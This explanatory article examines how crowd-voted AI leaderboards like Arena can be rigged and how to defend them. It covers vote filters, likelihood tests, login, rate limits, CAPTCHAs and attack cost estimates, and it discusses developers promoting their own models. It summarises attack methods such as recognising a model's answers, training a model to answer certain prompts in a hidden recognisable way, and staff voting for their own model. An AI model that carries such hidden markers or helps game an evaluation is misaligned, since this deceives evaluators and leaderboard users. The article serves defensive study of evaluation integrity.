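| 50 points | 46% | 220 |

Adding noise to the leaderboard's scores is a poor fit for a site whose main product is an accurate ranking. The noise would catch almost no dishonest voters unless it were large enough to make the order of the top models nearly random. False scores would also conflict with Arena's policy of publishing its ranking software and some of its votes so that anyone can audit the leaderboard.

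### Suspending voters and filtering votes

Min and colleagues tested three defences against their own simulated attacks. The simplest suspends anyone who makes the same choice many times in a row. In their trial, they discarded a voter's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row. This removed about 80% of the rank gained by target-only attackers who abstained whenever the target was absent. With 129 models, a particular target has a 21% chance of not appearing in 100 consecutive battles, so these attackers often triggered the rule.

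Many honest visitors also chat without voting. Suspending someone who never votes discards no votes, but a visitor who tries 100 prompts before starting to vote would lose their first 200 votes. The rule also detects only one habit, and Min and colleagues point out that an attacker need not have it.

Their second defence was Huang and colleagues' likelihood test. It detected target-only attackers who voted at random in other battles, and omnipresent attackers who used the full voting record. It had trouble detecting omnipresent attackers who used only the published scores, probably because they vote against whichever model is closer to the target's score. When both models are stronger than the target, the closer one is the weaker of the two, so the rigged vote goes to the model that most people would prefer anyway. The targets in the main test started at 92nd place on average, and for a target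 at that rank, about half of the battles that don't include it are between two stronger models.

The third defence discards results that contradict the existing scores, regardless of who cast the vote. With a limit of 70%, for example, the site drops any vote in which the losing model had more than a 70% predicted chance of winning. The table shows how many places the targets still gained after 20,000 battles.

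| Limit | Target-only, abstaining otherwise | Omnipresent, full record | Omnipresent, published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

With the filter at its strictest setting, omnipresent voting still gained six to seven places, compared with nine to ten without the filter. The filter can't do much about rigging among close rivals, because a predicted win rate of 70% requires a gap of 147 points. In November the first and fifteenth models were only 34 points apart, so the filter would have kept every vote in battles among the top fifteen.

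Filtering out upsets would also distort honest results. If a model wins 75 of 100 battles and the site discards the 25 upsets, the remaining votes show it winning every time. If a new model's early score was too low, it would be hard to correct, because the site would discard the model's wins over much stronger opponents. Min and colleagues measured how far the filter reduced the attackers' gains, but not how far it moved the scores when nobody was cheating.

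### Voters who always help one model

The likelihood test measures how surprising each result is but doesn't account for which model benefits. Someone who votes for the same model in ten evenly matched battles gets exactly the same T as someone who votes for ten different models.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking directly which model a voter's record benefits. An honest person's votes should help a given model's rank in some battles and hurt it in others, so a long series of votes that always helps the same model is suspicious. This check could also reveal omnipresent voting, since it covers battles in which the target model doesn't appear.

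The researchers did not test the idea, and its false alarm rate would depend on how many models the site checks. If each honest vote has an even chance of helping a particular model, the chance that 20 votes all help that model is about one in a million. But a site that checked 300 models for each of 100,000 voters could flag up to 29 honest people by coincidence. It would also flag people who sincerely prefer one model's style. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that rigging would remain hard to detect if a group shared the work or an attacker rigged only some of their votes.

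They also recommend that sites stop people from viewing many battles without voting, as target-only attackers often do. TTS Arena, which ranks programs that read text aloud, has such a rule, "One choice, no skips". Visitors must also listen to enough of both recordings before they can vote.

Compulsory voting would probably not slow an attacker down, since Huang and colleagues' simulated attack took about as many interactions either way. It would give the site a longer record to examine, with about 65 votes for every one on the target instead of just one. But honest visitors with no preference would also have to choose, which adds careless votes. A site could reduce that problem by allowing ties, although TTS Arena does not.

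### Giving doubtful votes less weight

A site can weight each voter's votes and reduce the weight for voters who seem unreliable, without deciding whether they are honest. Statisticians have done this since 1979 with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rate from repeated ratings of the same items. Two recent studies build on the idea in neighbouring fields. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) applies it to AI models that act as judges, and describes versions of the Bradley-Terry model that include each judge's quality. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) deals with evaluators who may be hostile, and lowers the trust scores of those whose ratings deviate from the others'.

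Arena's data are less suitable for detecting dishonest voters. Visitors write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same pair of answers, and an average of 3.5 votes per person is too few to estimate anyone's reliability. Agreement with the majority is also a poor measure of honesty if attackers cast most of the votes, which could happen with a new model that has few votes.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, a theoretical paper by Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, divides voters into honest ones, who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and malicious ones, who try to spoil the ranking. Promoting one model is a different goal, and a method that limits the total damage to the ranking may still let that model gain a few places.

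Fleisig and colleagues' weighting scheme depends on the winning model instead of the voter. They rank the models by their head-to-head results and give the model in place r the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

With β = 0, all wins count equally, while with β = 1, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. This should weaken attacks that vote for poor models against a target's rivals, but a rigged win for a target near the top would keep most of its weight. The researchers tested the scheme only against added copies of models.

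The scheme also changes the results of honest voting. If the top two models each win 50 of their 100 battles, full weighting turns this into 50 wins against 25, which on its own would imply a gap of 120 points. A smaller β would reduce this distortion but also weaken the protection.

### The cost of false accusations

A threshold of 0.01 means that the likelihood test wrongly flags about 1% of honest voters, or 1,000 out of 100,000. If there are also 100 attackers and the test catches 90 of them, only 8% of the voters it flags are attackers. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 would reduce the number of honest voters flagged to about ten, but a voter in the ten-vote example would then need eight upsets instead of six to be flagged.

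The 1% false-positive rate also holds only if all honest voters share the same preferences. Some might have unusual but sincere tastes and prefer the generally weaker model 40% of the time instead of 20%. After 30 votes, the test flags anyone who chose the weaker model at least 12 times. That catches 90% of random voters and just under 1% of typical honest ones, but also 57% of those with unusual tastes. If they made up 5% of the 100,000 voters, the test would wrongly flag about 2,850 of them. More votes make the problem worse, because a longer record makes these voters easier to distinguish from the majority.

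Such groups very likely exist, since Fleisig and colleagues found that models' win rates vary widely between languages and types of prompt. A site could compare voters only with others who use the same language or ask similar questions, but some languages have too few votes for that. Preferences also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) concerns rising standards among Arena's voters, and a test based on old votes might wrongly flag voters as dishonest when their preferences have changed.

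Careful voters are probably less likely to be mistaken for dishonest ones. The students in Chiang and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 87% to 89% of battles, while Arena's users preferred it in 81%. Checking the facts led to fewer upsets, so it would lower a person's T.

Outsiders cannot check how often a site wrongly accuses voters of dishonesty. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it uses do not identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes. The lack of identifiers protects privacy, but it also means that only Arena can run tests on individual voters or measure how often those tests are wrong.

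Wrongly removing votes can also change the ranking, because all of these methods are most likely to remove upsets. A win-rate filter would probably have removed the two upsets that decided first place in the set of 57,477 Arena votes, along with many others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader in the same set by reversing three votes, so a filter that caught nearly all rigged votes could still miss enough to decide first place.

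## Limiting who may vote and how often

A test of voting records can only judge votes that people have already cast. A site can also make those votes more expensive to cast, by requiring an account, limiting how much each account can do or blocking automated visitors. Huang and colleagues compare such rules by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the detector

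N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number the site allows each account. An action is an interaction or a vote, whichever the site limits. The half-brackets mean N/m is rounded up, because an attacker can't buy part of an account.

In the simulation, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 45,000 interactions. Suppose the site allows 100 interactions per account and an account costs $1 (both figures are invented). The attacker then needs 450 accounts, which cost $450, plus $440 for the detectors, for a total of $890. The table shows how the total changes under other rules. All its prices are invented except the $440 and the $2.20.

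| Price of an account | Actions per account | Further rule | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account needed | Unlimited | None | $440 |
| $1 | 100 | None | $890 |
| $1 | 10 | None | $4,940 |
| $10 | 100 | None | $4,940 |
| $1 | 100 | A CAPTCHA for each action, at $0.002 | $980 |
| $1 | 100 | A new prompt and detector for each action, at $2.20 | $99,450 |

(The last total leaves out the $440, which pays for 200 reusable detectors.)

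Allowing each account a tenth as many actions has the same effect as making accounts ten times as expensive. The number of interactions an attack needs, N, also varies. If the target model appeared in one battle in 150, the same attack would take about 104,000 interactions and $1,040 worth of accounts. The omnipresent voting strategy described by Min and colleagues would reduce N.

### Do fresh prompts really cost $99,000?

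A rule against repeated prompts looks far more effective than the others only if every prompt needs its own detector. A detector like InterPol works on unfamiliar prompts and needs about $1,000 worth of answers to cover 300 models. With it, the attack would cost about $1,450, including the same $450 for accounts. False alarms would add votes in the wrong battles, but they would not offset the $98,000 saved by not needing a detector for each prompt.

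For closed models, Fleisig and colleagues need only one new answer per prompt from the target model. At the highest price Huang and colleagues assumed, a 512-token answer costs about a quarter of a cent, so answers to 45,000 prompts cost $115. The method recognised GPT models poorly, so $115 is a lower limit on what a useful detector would cost.

Rejecting all votes on repeated prompts would also affect honest visitors. According to LMArena, around 70% of each month's prompts are new. If the other 30% repeat earlier ones, the rule would discard far more votes than Arena's present limit, which removes 10%. Giving votes on repeated prompts less weight would lose less data.

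### Accounts, limits and bot detection

Huang and colleagues consider login the most effective way to raise the cost of an account. A site can tie each account to an email address, a social media profile or a phone number, so an attacker needs a separate one for every account. Most honest visitors already have one and pay nothing. An email check mainly stops people who would vote repeatedly on impulse. A phone check could also stop someone with a small budget, but probably not a well-funded company. Login also has a drawback for the leaderboard, since people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

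Rate limits reduce m. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' activity, for example on the median. But about half of honest visitors would reach a limit set at the median, including the enthusiasts who supply many of the votes. A higher limit would inconvenience fewer people but make the attack easier.

The formula also treats m as a fixed total, but many rate limits reset. If each account could take 100 actions a day, 50 accounts would complete 45,000 interactions in nine days and cost $50 instead of $450. A daily limit therefore slows an attacker more than it raises the cost of the attack. The delay matters most when the attacker has a deadline, such as a product launch.

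Limits on accounts can also make rigging harder to see. If the 696 votes for the target are spread over 450 accounts, each account casts only one or two of them, far too few for a test of voting records to detect. The site's operators would have to notice that the accounts were acting together.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Commercial services solve them for a fee, so Huang and colleagues treat a CAPTCHA as a price per action. At a hypothetical price of $0.002, this adds $90 to the cost of the attack, but it also makes every honest visitor solve a puzzle for each vote. A CAPTCHA would deter someone running a free script, but hardly anyone willing to pay.

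Perfect bot detection could raise the cost much more, because people would then have to cast the votes. At one minute per battle, 45,000 battles would take 750 hours, or $7,500 at a hypothetical wage of $10 an hour.

Real bot detection is less reliable. Arena already used protection from the internet company Cloudflare before the study by Huang and colleagues. Yet in October 2024 the program written by Zhao and colleagues sent 100 prompts to the live site and voted on every battle. That is far fewer than 45,000, and Arena may have discarded the votes later, but it shows that small-scale automation could get through.

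Even perfect bot detection would not stop an attacker from paying people to vote. Huang and colleagues concede that stopping a well-funded attacker is almost impossible, because the attacker could hire many people to vote. They therefore judge these defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack.

### What Arena requires now

In January 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that Arena was adding login and reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA test. Login is still optional for text battles. Arena's April 2026 help page lists direct chat, side-by-side comparisons, images and video as features that need an account. In November, Arena's home page offered Battle mode to logged-out visitors.

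Arena's published rules don't exclude votes from visitors without an account. Its leaderboard policy has no rule on who may vote, and in its FAQ Arena invites people to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. For the text leaderboard, the cost per account may therefore be close to zero, although Arena can still recognise repeat visitors by other signs, such as internet addresses. To vote on images or video, people must sign up through Google or with an email address, and Arena rejects temporary email addresses.

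Although Arena invites people to vote without limit, it restricts how often they can use each model and how often they can chat overall, partly to prevent automated use, and doesn't sell exemptions. Its help page gives no figures, so outsiders can't put a value on m. Visitors without an account have lower limits. In August 2026 Arena was also testing a daily credit balance, but battles in text and code didn't count towards it, so it would not have slowed an attacker there.

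Arena relies more on filtering votes after people have cast them. Arena's changelog records the main changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Tighter limits on repeated prompts (about 10% of votes) and on prompts that ask for a model's identity (under 4%) |
| September 2025 | Removal of votes by people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous |
| January 2026 | More consistent filtering in all arenas, and limits on duplicates for text-to-image and video |
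| March 2026 | Only the person who wrote a video prompt may vote on the results |

Only the September 2025 filter looks for suspicious voters. Arena said the filter was meant to remove arbitrary votes, but did not say how many it removes or mention rigging. When Arena began filtering more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed. The earlier filtering may have missed few bad votes, or the filters may still miss the best-disguised ones.

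The video rule removed an unusual way for a group to cast many votes on one pair of videos without waiting for the site to draw the target model again. Voting used to take place on the chat service Discord, where other members could see a prompt and its videos and vote on them too.

### Evidence of rigging on the live site

Arena's team said in the January 2025 paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. No reliable report since then has confirmed a case of rigged voting. An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged votes and profited from bets on the result, but LMArena disputed that the attack could have worked.

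The motive is easier to establish. In January 2025, Mousterou (2025) pointed out that Polymarket, a betting site, was using Arena's leaderboard to settle bets on which AI model would be top at the end of the month. Kalshi, a similar site, now uses the leaderboard to settle a larger market on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. By 14 August 2026, people had traded more than $8.7 million on that market, according to the Brazilian newspaper Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026).

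Each Kalshi contract pays $1 if the chosen company wins and nothing otherwise. The market gave ChatGPT a 14.5% chance, which corresponds to a price of about 14.5 cents. Contracts bought for $1,000 at that price would have paid nearly $6,900 if ChatGPT had won, before fees and assuming the purchase did not move the price. This is far more than the $890 in the worked example.

The comparison exaggerates how easy the profit would be, because the $890 covers a rise of only one place on an old copy of the leaderboard, and a bettor would have to lift a model past every leading rival. Still, the bets give people with no connection to an AI company a motive to manipulate the ranking, and the false ranking would need to last only until the market's fixed closing date.

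The best-documented attempt to exploit the leaderboard involved a model rather than votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the publicly released version and changed its policies. Under the current policy, a developer who wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

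This could matter without any dishonest votes. Checking voters would not have revealed a problem, because people were voting for the answers they preferred.

### Leaderboards that choose their voters

Besides requiring a login, a site can restrict who may vote. TTS Arena's *Voting* describes a partly open system for speech programs. Voters need an account at least 30 days old on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their votes affect the public ratings only if they use an unaltered sentence from the site's pool. The site also makes each voter's computer solve a small calculation and silently excludes votes it considers risky.

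The 30-day rule adds little to the price of an account, but it prevents someone from creating hundreds of accounts on the day a new model appears. Silent exclusion keeps attackers from learning which of their votes count, though honest voters can't learn that the site has excluded them. The sentence pool stops attackers from choosing prompts that suit their target, but it also keeps honest people from testing what they need. For now, the site accepts only English.

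Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* takes its votes from a closed pool of the company's own contributors. Artificial Analysis counts only votes from screened evaluators in its image ratings. A closed pool is a much stronger barrier than an email check because an attacker has to be accepted as a contributor or recruit existing ones, and the operator knows who cast each vote.

Limiting who may vote also leaves the operator with fewer votes. In a version of the SEAL ranking led by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, most models had between about 7,400 and 15,500 votes, compared with an average of 43,000 on Arena's text leaderboard. For an evenly matched model with 10,000 votes, the margin of error is about 6.8 points, twice as wide as with 43,000. Each rigged vote would also count for more if a dishonest contributor got in.

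The greater drawback of limiting who may vote may be that it changes whose preferences the ranking reflects. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated generated text very differently than schoolteachers did. An operator who chooses the voters can control their qualifications, but the results may not hold for other users. In a related argument for open voting, LMArena says its visitors include experts whom data-labelling firms can't hire.

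Weak evidence suggests that expert panels produce steadier rankings. Changing the leader of MT-bench, which uses expert judges, required removing 2.7% of the votes, compared with 0.0035% on Chatbot Arena. But on Search Arena, which also has an open crowd, it required removing 0.25% (61 of 24,469 votes), according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The two crowd leaderboards differ by a factor of about 70, while MT-bench and Search Arena differ by a factor of only 11, so much of the gap between MT-bench and Chatbot Arena may have little to do with who votes.

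Arena has tried to obtain expert judgements without restricting who may vote. Its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses only the hardest and most specialised prompts, about 5.5% of all prompts. Selecting prompts does not show whether the voter can judge the answers. If the same share applied to the text leaderboard's 9.2 million votes, the Expert ranking would be based on about 500,000 votes, and an attacker would need fewer votes to change it than to change the text leaderboard.

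### When a developer votes for its own model

Checks on voters are least effective against a company that wants to promote its own model. The company can identify its model's responses by checking its server logs or a watermark. Huang and colleagues point out that it can also use its knowledge of the training data to choose prompts on which the model is easy to recognise, or train the model to respond to certain prompts in a hidden, recognisable way. Logs are less useful for open-weight models, which other companies can run on their own servers.

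Such a company pays almost nothing for the detector and avoids the cost of $2.20 per prompt. Requiring new prompts therefore has little effect, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge for watermarked models.

A new model may also get extra battles. For example, two Yi-Lightning models each seemed to appear in about 20% of battles. In April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still listed more frequent sampling of new and leading public models as an example of its adjustments, but the later version omits this example.

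At a share of 20%, casting 696 votes for the target takes about 3,480 interactions, or 35 accounts at 100 interactions each. A company could ask 35 employees to use their own accounts, and at one minute per battle each would finish in less than two hours. They would pass login, phone checks, CAPTCHAs and bot detection because they are real people with real accounts.

A site could forbid developers' staff to vote on their own company's models, but it can't tell from a personal email address where a voter works. It could also wait for more votes before publishing a new model's score. Raising Arena's minimum from 1,000 votes to 10,000 would increase the number of extra wins needed for a seven-point gain from about 20 to about 200, but it would also delay the ranking.
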